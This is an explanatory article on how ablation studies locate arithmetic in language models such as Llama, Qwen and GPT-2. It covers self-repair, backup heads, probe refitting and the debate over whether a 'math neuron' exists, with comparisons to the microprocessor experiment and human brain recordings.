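The same search sometimes returned heads that affected many tasks, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads and excluded from the main results. Two of those in Llama-3.1-8B show how much depends on the choice of language test:

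| Heads ablated | GSM8K | Arithmetic | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 85.3% | 68.0% | 79.3% |
| Five math heads | 37.8% | 25.1% | 67.5% | 78.5% |
| Head 29 of layer 1 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 30.0% |
| Head 31 of layer 1 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 67.8% | 31.5% |

Removing head 29 clearly does general damage, because every score collapses. Without it, the model often repeated one sentence on GSM8K and wrote the same function in reply to different programming questions. Removing head 31 also does damage beyond arithmetic, but a researcher who tested only mathematics and MMLU could miss it. The HellaSwag score falls nearly to the level of guessing, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, falls from 68.3% to zero. Yet MMLU drops by only 0.2 points while both arithmetic scores are destroyed, a larger contrast than removing the five math heads produces.

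Bair and colleagues describe the Arithmetic benchmark as multiple-choice, but a damaged model that chose between a few options should still get some right by luck. A score of exactly zero suggests that the model has to rank the correct answer above all other possible continuations. That would make Arithmetic's format more demanding than that of the four general benchmarks, so the comparison between them would not be fully fair. For the math heads, scores on factual questions with short written answers would help settle how much the format matters.

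### How the units compare

| Unit | Study and model | Removed | Effect on arithmetic | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Nikankin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | All neurons matching one rule | From 95% to about 66% on sums covered by the rule | Smaller loss on other sums |
| MLP neurons | Du and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 320 neurons | Addition from 92.0% to 0.3% | No language score |
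| Weights | Christ and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.5–1.8% of all weights | Nearly all of GSM8K lost | About the same loss as with random weights |
| Attention heads | Yu and Ananiadou, Llama-7B | One head | Addition from 96.8% to 42.9% | Division from 51.4% to 48.2% |
| Attention heads | Bair and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | One head | GSM8K from 78.5% to 50.4% | General average unchanged |
| Attention heads | Bair and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Five heads | Arithmetic from 85.3% to 25.1% | General average down 1.0 points |

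A head is far larger than a neuron, so counting units makes heads look more specialised. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head has roughly 100 times as many weights as one MLP neuron. A head can also be a bottleneck, since a single head may carry one of the two numbers to the last token. The late MLP neurons produce the answer together, so ablating one usually has little effect. These differences would explain why ablating one head can have a large effect, while the known results for neurons involve groups.

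The evidence for selectivity also varies in strength. The neuron studies show in the most detail what the units do, down to changing a chosen digit, but they mainly compare sums with other sums. The studies of weights and heads include language tests, but these mostly use an easier format than the arithmetic tests. Han and colleagues ablated neurons and tested both arithmetic and language, but they chose the neurons using formal reasoning tasks that included much more than arithmetic.

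Most of the detailed neuron results also come from Llama models that read a number of up to three digits as one token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read digits separately might calculate differently. Baeumel and colleagues' results for Gemma suggest that some of the organisation carries over, but not that the same small sets of neurons exist. A researcher could test this more directly by ablating the 320 neurons whose removal destroys addition in Llama-3-8B, both during the spelling-out task and on ordinary prose. The losses could then be compared with those from ablating neurons that are equally active on each kind of text.

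## Why a small drop does not prove that a unit is unused

Ablating one MLP neuron usually does little damage to a model's arithmetic. The neuron may play no part in the calculation, but the drop in performance can also be small when the neuron contributes to the answer in the intact model. Other units may carry the same information, or later layers may make up for the loss.

### Two neurons that can each supply the answer

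Two hypothetical neurons, A and B, both help a model complete "226 - 68 =" with 158. With both removed, the model scores 157 slightly above 158, so the correct answer has a margin of -1. In one version of the model, each neuron adds 3 to the margin. In another, they act only through a later neuron, which adds 6 if at least one of them is active.

| Ablated | Margin if A and B add up | Margin if either is enough | Model's answer |
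|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 158 |
| A | 2 | 5 | 158 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 158 |
| A and B | -1 | -1 | 157 |

In both versions, ablating either neuron alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but ablating both makes the answer wrong. The margin shows each neuron's contribution in the first version, but in the second it doesn't change when only one neuron is ablated, so no measure of the model's output could distinguish A from a neuron that does nothing.

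To detect this kind of backup, the researcher can compare the joint drop with the sum of the separate drops:

$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

$I$ is $6-3-3=0$ in the first version and $6-0-0=6$ in the second when measured on the margin. It is 1 in both when measured on accuracy, so accuracy can make two neurons whose effects add up look like backups for each other. The heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B, several of which support the same answer, may be closer to the first version because each writes its own contribution to the residual stream.

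Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found strong redundancy in ten small transformers trained to sort lists of integers. Ye looked at attention heads and MLP layers that had large gradients but caused little damage when ablated individually. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. In one network, the separate ablations slightly raised accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye says the joint loss is 14 times what the individual results predict, but that ratio uses the average single loss. Using the sum of the single losses would be fairer and would give a smaller ratio.

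Redundancy can also make ablation and activation patching disagree. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the margin of 158 over 294 on "226 - 68 =", making it 2, and each subtract 3 from it on "226 + 68 =". Zeroing either neuron on the subtraction leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still right and the neuron looks dispensable. Replacing either neuron's value with its value from the addition gives a margin of $1-3=-2$, and the model answers 294.

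*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that this can happen with any number of such parts, from two up. Ablation measures how much a part contributes on one input, while patching measures the difference between its contributions on two inputs, and neither quantity limits the other. The construction in the proof has no repair mechanism, so a small effect under ablation combined with a large one under patching doesn't show that later layers have compensated.

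### How later layers can make up for a loss

Later layers sometimes compensate for an ablated part within the same forward pass, without retraining. To measure this, researchers distinguish the part's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the part's own output adds to a token's logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the part and let every later layer respond.

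McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the total and direct effects of ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

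Two changes explained the difference. When the researchers ablated an important attention layer, such as layer 18, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the only cause of the compensation.

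Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then

$$\text{self-repair} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.$$

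Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of this repair comes from normalisation. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length most, or keeping the normalisation divisors fixed.

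Another part comes from individual MLP neurons that partly cancel the head's output. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the most important such neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved differ between prompts, so they are hard to find with a search that averages over many sums.

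*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, even without ablation, each layer in five of seven model families tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written. Changing the strength of one layer's output also changed the next layer's correction. In Llama 3.1 8B, number tokens such as "26" were among those with the most corrections. The study measured whole layers, so it doesn't show how much of a single neuron's output the next layer cancels, but it gives another reason to expect ablation to understate a unit's direct contribution.

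### Backups and counterweights

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, in the task of completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for supplying the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the right name's margin over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

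The researchers also prove that testing units only in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant unit, because both can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. They therefore measure each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already ablated, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

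Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on at all. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one MLP neuron was responsible for about half of the margin between the two answers. Instead of removing such a neuron outright, they changed its signal in steps. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal value, $\lambda = -1$ is the value the neuron has on the opposite statement, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. The contribution of a later unit then roughly followed a straight line:

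$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda.$$

Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They call these 52 units counterweights. A counterweight opposes the main neuron's signal in the normal model, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then jump. In the GPT-2 task, the seven heads that followed the straight-line rule were also counterweights.

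Ablating a dormant backup alone changes nothing, but ablating a counterweight, a unit that opposes the right answer, raises the score. A neuron may therefore be part of how the model does arithmetic even if removing it slightly improves arithmetic scores. However, neither of the tasks was arithmetic. For the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth, so counterweights may be less common among arithmetic neurons.

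### When the information is still there

An ablation can also fail to remove the information it targets. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a layer's activations. Researchers often find the direction a probe uses, remove it from the layer and measure how much the model's accuracy drops. They take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the quantity, and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't.

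Jiang's models had to keep track of a changing state. In the parity task, they read a string of zeros and ones and output at each step whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Two other tasks required tracking the order of three items and the nesting depth of brackets. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In one transformer on the bracket task, both the old and the new probe were 100% accurate. Across all the small models, 58 of 60 new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

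Suppose a layer has two coordinates that both hold the same quantity $y$, so its vector is $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second. Since $y$ remains available in both cases, neither result shows whether the model needs it.

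To remove more of the information, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction, and trained another on what remained, until no probe beat chance or the process reached a fixed limit. In small models on the parity and ordering tasks, removing one direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing all the collected directions reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

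Jiang then tested two larger pretrained models on parity, removing 256 of the 768 directions in one layer. Pythia-160M lost 0.71 of its accuracy above chance, and Mamba-130M, which is not a transformer, lost 0.89. When 256 random directions were removed instead, they lost 0.024 and 0.013. Even the targeted removal was usually incomplete, since the final probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs on the pretrained models.

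A probe can read information that the model doesn't need at that layer. In one small Mamba model, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, where guessing scores 50%, but the model's own accuracy didn't fall. The model may have used information from elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

These were directions in state-tracking tasks, so the sizes of the losses don't apply to arithmetic neurons. But ablating one MLP neuron also removes only one direction from its layer's output, and copies of the same information may remain. A researcher can test for this by training a probe to read, say, the last digit of the answer, then ablating the neuron and training a new probe on the same layer. If the new probe does equally well, the ablation has not removed the information about that digit, so a small drop in the model's accuracy cannot show that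 the model doesn't need that information.

### Removing several layers at once in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* tested joint removal in five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It used cases in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign while calculating a determinant or integrating by parts. The researchers replayed each solution up to the error and measured the difference between the wrong sign's logit and the correct sign's logit.

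They zeroed single attention heads, then removed the direction that separates minus from plus from the output of single MLP layers, and finally removed that direction from five chosen layers at once. On held-out errors, no single head they tested lowered the lead by more than 0.45 logits. These are the results for the layers:

| Model and task | Fall in lead, best single layer | Fall in lead, chosen layers together | Average fall, 40 random five-layer sets |
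|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, integration | 3.46 | 7.09 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, determinants | 1.79 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | 0.46 | 2.52 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, determinants | 0.52 | 1.24 | -0.49 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, determinants | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Phi-4-14B, determinants | 0.21 | 0.19 | 2.70 |

Removing the direction from five of Qwen's layers at once changed the sign in 24 of 147 cases, compared with about 2 for random sets. Testing the layers one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered much.

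The numbers only partly support the researchers' view that this pattern is a sign of self-repair. In Llama's integration errors, the two strongest layers had separate effects of 3.46 and 2.62, which add up to 6.08 of the joint 7.09. Those layers may each produce part of the effect without backing each other up. Qwen provides better evidence of backup, because even five layers with an effect of 0.46 each would add up to only 2.30, slightly less than the joint effect.

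Joint removal did not work in every model. In Phi-4, removing the direction from random layers did more damage than removing it from the chosen ones. Even mean ablation of the 15 MLP layers that contributed most directly to the sign lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits, compared with a typical lead of 17.8. That test used the same determinant errors that had been used to choose the layers. The sign may be spread even more widely in Phi-4, or the remaining parts may make up for the loss. The single-layer and five-layer tests removed only the sign direction, so they don't show what the models would lose without those layers' other outputs.

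### Ways to look for hidden contributions

A quick first check for an MLP neuron is to compare its direct effect on the margin with the drop after ablation. If the neuron directly adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the margin by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. A direct effect near zero is harder to interpret, because an early neuron can influence the answer entirely through later layers.

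The other remedies need more computation:

| Remedy | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate growing sets, such as the top 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 candidates | One test per set, plus controls of every size | The result depends on the ranking |
| Ablate every pair of $n$ candidates | $n(n-1)/2$ tests | It misses backups that appear only when three or more units are gone |
| Ablate a main set, then retest $n$ other candidates | $2n+2$ tests, including the intact model | The researcher must already know the main set |
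| Remove a whole subspace | One new probe per direction, often 100 or more | Information that a linear probe cannot read may remain |
| Refit a probe after ablation | One new probe | It tests whether information remains, not whether the model uses it |

Retesting every neuron in Llama-3-8B after ablating a main set would take as much computation as the original search. Gradients can reduce that computation. Gong and colleagues used a gradient method to estimate each head's effect with and without the main heads, and identified the backup heads almost as well as with real ablations. For single neurons, such estimates can only shortlist candidates for real ablations.

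Removing a larger set also does more general damage. In Jiang's small transformer on the bracket task, removing 32 random directions eliminated 3.8% of the accuracy above chance, but removing 100 eliminated 58.6%. Removing sets of neurons carries the same risk, and in some models every ability collapses if the set includes just three critical neurons.

The researcher should therefore measure the damage to language and ablate a matched control set at every set size. Suppose that ablating 20 candidate neurons lowers the margin on sums by 3 and ablating 20 control neurons lowers it by 0.2, while with 200 neurons in each set the drops are 6 and 5.5. The result with 20 neurons is much better evidence that the candidates contribute to arithmetic, even though ablating 200 does more damage.

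## What a selective drop says about a "math neuron"

Suppose a researcher has avoided every problem described so far. The hook is in the right place, and the arithmetic and language tests are equally demanding. Ablating one unit lowers the score on held-out sums far more than ablating matched controls does, while the language score barely changes. The model therefore needs that unit for those sums. The name "math neuron" usually implies much more, so it helps to separate the claims people make with it.

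### Five claims about one unit

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The unit fires on math | Stronger activation on sums than on other text full of numbers | Whether the activity affects the answer |
| The model needs it for these test items | A drop on held-out sums that exceeds the drop from matched controls | Whether the same holds for other sums and other wordings |
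| The model needs it for arithmetic in every format | Drops on digits, number words, code and word problems, for each operation | What the unit contributes |
| It performs a known step of the calculation | Correct predictions of which sums will fail, and of the new answer when the researcher changes the unit's value | Whether it has other jobs |
| It does nothing else | No effect on any other kind of text | Rare uses that no test has covered |

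A selective drop shows only that the model depends on the unit for the tested items. To show that the unit performs a known step, the researcher has to predict an effect that general damage would not produce. For example, if neuron 12,439 in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B supports subtraction results between 150 and 180, ablating it should lower the margin on "226 - 68 =" but not on "900 - 200 =". Raising its activation on the second problem should make answers between 150 and 180 more likely.

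No finite set of tests can prove that a unit does nothing besides arithmetic, though a single counterexample can refute it. If the unit also had a rare second function, such as processing Roman numerals, ablating it would barely change perplexity, which averages over every token. A better way to look for other functions is to search a large and varied collection of text for the passages on which the unit is most active, then ablate it on those passages.

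Someone who tests a unit only on sums and a few language benchmarks may miss the kind of text to which it responds most strongly. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can mislead for the same reason. Researchers choose the test pictures themselves, so they may never show the cell the patterns that produce its strongest response.

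### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) is a well-known warning against naming a part after a task. Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether each method led to the right conclusion.

They used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors that could run three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. If removing a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might call it "the Donkey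 Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions that any program can use. One such function is the full adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry. Suppose removing a transistor makes the adder give the wrong answer only when both digits and the carry are 1. A game that never needs this combination while it starts will run normally, and a game that does may crash, even though the transistor does the same job in both. The simulation covered only the start of each game, so Pitfall might have needed the "Donkey Kong transistor" a few seconds later.

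Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Jonas and Kording show five examples, none of which is directly involved in setting that brightness. They suspect that both the activity and the brightness changed with the stage of the game.

They also suggest that removing transistors could have given more meaningful results if the processor had carried out the same mathematical operation at every step. In a language model, bare sums come much closer to meeting that condition than word problems do.

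The analogy has limits, and Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from processors to brains. An important difference is that a language model stores what it has learned in its own weights, whereas the instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory, outside the processor. No transistor could therefore be dedicated to that game. Training can adapt some of a model's weights to a common task, so a unit dedicated to arithmetic is possible.

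Addition is also a much simpler task than a video game. It would be reasonable to call a transistor inside an adder an "addition transistor", because the circuit adds in every program. So the warning applies most strongly to a unit named after a complex benchmark such as GSM8K, and less strongly to one that affects every kind of addition.

### Carrying numbers, reading them and formatting the answer

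A model can need a unit for sums even if the unit does no calculating. It may carry the operands (the numbers in the problem) to the last token, as some attention heads in Llama do. It may recognise numerals, or it may make the model answer with a number instead of a word. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of damage:

| What the unit does | Copying a number from a story | "What month is six months after August?" | Wrong answers to bare sums |
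|---|---|---|---|
| Carries operands | Often fails | May fail | Usually numbers |
| Recognises numerals | Fails if the story uses digits | Holds up | Usually numbers |
| Makes the answer a number | Fails | Holds up | Often words or symbols |
| Calculates | Holds up | Fails if the model solves it by adding | Usually numbers |

The question about August is useful because it contains no digits and its answer is not a number. The copying test is less decisive because a head could carry numbers only when the model is doing sums, while other heads do the copying.

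Activation patching can separate operands from results more precisely. The researcher runs the model on "226 - 68 =", whose answer is 158, but gives the unit its value from another subtraction. The entries below are the answers that should become more likely:

| Source of the unit's value | If it carries the first number | If it carries the second number | If it carries the result |
|---|---|---|---|
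| "200 - 42 =" | 132 | 184 | 158 |
| "300 - 100 =" | 232 | 126 | 200 |

With the first source, a unit that carries the first number supplies 200, so the model's answer should move towards 200 - 68 = 132. A unit that carries the result supplies 158 and changes nothing. An irrelevant unit would also change nothing, so the second source is needed to tell the two apart. A single unit will seldom change the final answer, so the researcher should check which of the candidate answers gains log-probability.

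To identify a problem with the format, the researcher can compare the right answer only with other numbers:

$$P(158 \mid \text{number}) = \frac{P(158)}{\sum_{n} P(n)},$$

where the sum covers every number token. Suppose that ablating the unit lowers the probability of 158 from 90% to 30%. If the total probability of all numbers falls from 95% to 32%, then 158 still has 94% of what remains, compared with 95% before. The model has mostly lost the tendency to answer with a number. If the total stays at 95%, the share of 158 falls to 32%, so the model still answers with numbers but can no longer tell which is right. That could be a failure to calculate or a failure to fetch or read the operands, and the other tests can help to distinguish between them.

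### Neurons that add numbers, months and hours

The most detailed evidence that particular neurons perform a known step comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary sums and on questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. When the interval in the question was no longer than one full cycle, such as 12 months, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

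To find the month six months after August, the model first calculates 6 + 8 = 14, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the names of the months in a circle and could have found the answer by moving around it.

To show this, the researchers looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries one quantity, such as the starting month or the result. They used 8 directions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and ordinary addition, out of 4,096 dimensions. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are these directions, $h_o$ is the vector from the original prompt and $h_c$ the vector from another prompt, then the patched vector is

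$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o).$$

This replaces only the part of the vector that lies along the chosen directions. For the calendar and clock questions, the researchers could replace the starting point or the offset with over 95% success just before the MLP of layer 18. Immediately after that MLP, success in replacing the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now replace the result. The inputs must therefore have combined in that layer.

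Feucht and colleagues then patched between different kinds of question. Copying the result from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Such patches succeeded at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Patches from month questions produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

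The researchers next looked for the neurons responsible. If $d_n$ is neuron $n$'s output vector, the share of its length that lies along the result directions is

$$\omega_n = \frac{\lVert R^\top d_n \rVert}{\lVert d_n \rVert}.$$

In layer 18, 28 neurons had a share above 0.4 for addition. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the layer's more than 14,000 other neurons reduced it only to 86%. This is a much stricter comparison than zeroing a few random sets of 28, although some of the other neurons may matter for large numbers, where most of the remaining errors occurred.

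The 28 neurons divide the addition into smaller problems. The model represents a sum $s$ by its position on several circles, each with its own period $T$:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi s}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi s}{T}\right).$$

The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the sums 4, 14 and 24 share one position, so this circle gives the last digit. On the circle with period 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. Each neuron is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, and it writes to the circle with the matching period. When the researchers zeroed just the two neurons with period 2 on questions about months, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. A failure to read numerals or format the answer would not produce this pattern.

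These results strongly support the claim that the 28 neurons perform a known step of addition. Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by altering its positions on the circles, but only after enlarging the circles tenfold. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's summary, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The results come from one model, and the researchers did not test backward questions such as "What month is four months before July?"

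"Math neuron" would be a poor name for any of the 28. It is too broad because these experiments show a role in addition and not in subtraction, multiplication or division, and too narrow because the neurons also help with questions that contain no mathematical notation. A researcher who put calendar questions in the language test would find that ablating these neurons damages both "arithmetic" and "language", and might wrongly conclude that they have no specific function. Every task in the study involves addition, so testing whether the neurons do anything else would still require ordinary text.

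Calendar questions need care as a control. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested the same model on months with sums of up to 96. The model was always right when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% accurate overall. When it gave the wrong month, it had often still added correctly. For "twenty months after October", patches into ordinary sums showed that the model had reached 30 but failed to convert it into June. To test a unit's role in addition, it is therefore best to use calendar questions with small sums, or to patch the result into an ordinary sum.

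### When one coordinate seems to do the work of a direction

The quantities in the Goodfire study lie along directions in the residual stream that can involve many coordinates at once. This makes results for hidden dimensions easy to misread. Suppose that the model represents a quantity $q$ along a direction $w$ of length 1, and later layers recover it by computing $w \cdot h$. If the only content of coordinate $k$ is its share of this quantity, $q\,w_k$, then zeroing the coordinate leaves

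$$w \cdot h' = q\,(1 - w_k^2).$$

If the direction uses all 4,096 coordinates equally, each entry is 1/64 and zeroing one coordinate removes about 0.02% of the signal. If one entry is 0.3, zeroing that coordinate removes 9%. That coordinate would stand out in a search over all the hidden dimensions, even though the others carry 91% of the signal.

Losing 9% of the direction's contribution can still change the answer. If the direction adds 20 to the margin of the right answer and other parts of the model subtract 19, zeroing the coordinate removes 1.8, so the margin falls from 1 to -0.8 and the model gets the sum wrong. Judged by accuracy alone, the coordinate would seem to supply the whole contribution, although it supplies only 9%. The coordinate may also hold parts of other directions, and losing those could explain some of the damage.

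A researcher who has found the direction can test this by removing it from every coordinate except $k$. The new vector is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,(w - w_k e_k),$$

where $e_k$ is 1 at coordinate $k$ and 0 elsewhere. If this does nearly as much damage as removing the whole direction, coordinate $k$ cannot do the work alone. If arithmetic survives, the coordinate may really be special. The second result requires some caution, because copies of the information may remain in other directions, as the experiments with refitted probes showed.

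MLP neurons can share a direction too. In the part of the residual stream that represents sums, the output vectors of the two neurons with period 2 are almost exactly parallel. One neuron is active when an even and an odd number are added. The other takes negative values when two even numbers are added, so it writes in the opposite direction. Ablating only one of them should mainly affect one kind of sum, and the effect might not show up in a test set with few such sums.

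### The dispute over whether neurons have one job

A math neuron would be more plausible if most neurons had a single job, and in October 2026 researchers began to argue publicly about whether they do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that they do. He thinks many researchers, including himself, misread the evidence when they used superposition to explain why neurons seem to respond to unrelated things.

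Cammarata's most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which appear in both. He also describes neurons that grow related "offshoots" during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

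Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, quoted in the newsletter thezvi. He counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately, as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, though thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

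Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His main objection, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), is that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times adds the concern that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture.

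Part of the disagreement is about how to count a neuron's meanings. Cammarata writes that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as one neuron with grouped meanings, because the network itself treats them as similar. Someone with a stricter definition could accept all his observations about the "do it yourself" neuron and still count several meanings. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, sorts neurons into those with one mode, mostly one, or several. Its examples include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a researcher could describe as having one main function or two functions.

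This choice of words matters less for an ablation than the damage does. Removing the "do it yourself" neuron also removes its response to "iy", whether or not the two responses serve one function. If Cammarata is right, a neuron that helps with sums probably has a main function that researchers can describe, which makes it more worthwhile to look for the step it performs. But that function is likely to be narrow, such as detecting odd sums, and the neuron may have offshoots outside arithmetic. His view therefore gives little support to the claim that one neuron is dedicated to arithmetic as a whole or does nothing else.

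A neuron could contribute to addition when its activation is negative and to something unrelated when it is positive. Cammarata's method could count these as two poles with one job each, but ordinary ablation removes both. A researcher can ablate only the negative pole by replacing the activation $h_n$ with $\max(h_n, 0)$, or only the positive pole by replacing it with $\min(h_n, 0)$. If one ablation damages sums and the other damages prose, the neuron has two functions that the researcher can separate.

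In Nanda's view, a clear pattern in a neuron's strongest activations does not rule out other roles. A researcher might find that all of the top 100 passages contain an addition and still miss an important effect at weaker activations or in combination with other neurons. This objection defeats the claim that the neuron does nothing else, but the claim that it performs a step of addition may still hold, because that requires only positive evidence about addition.

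Even if every neuron had exactly one job, removing one might do little damage. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep a model's loss from rising by more than 2.9%, across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This increase suggests that a prediction in a larger model depends on more neurons, so any one of them is less likely to be indispensable. It doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about meanings, since a model can use many neurons that each have a clear function.

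### Neurons that fire when people add

The phrase "math neurons" also appears in brain research. The University of Bonn's *"Math neurons" identified in the brain* (2022) reported that some human brain cells fire during addition and others during subtraction. The underlying study, *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain* (Kutter, Boström and colleagues, 2022), recorded 585 neurons in nine people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted in their temporal lobes to find the source of their seizures.

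The participants saw a number, then an instruction to add or subtract, and then a second number. The instruction was either a sign or a German word, "und" for addition or "weniger" for subtraction. While it was on the screen, the activity of 28 neurons (4.8%) depended on the operation. About six would have passed the researchers' 1% threshold by chance, so the group as a whole is convincing, though a few of the 28 may be false positives. For 20 of the 28, the activity depended only on the operation, not on whether it appeared as a sign or a word, or on any other factor the researchers tested.

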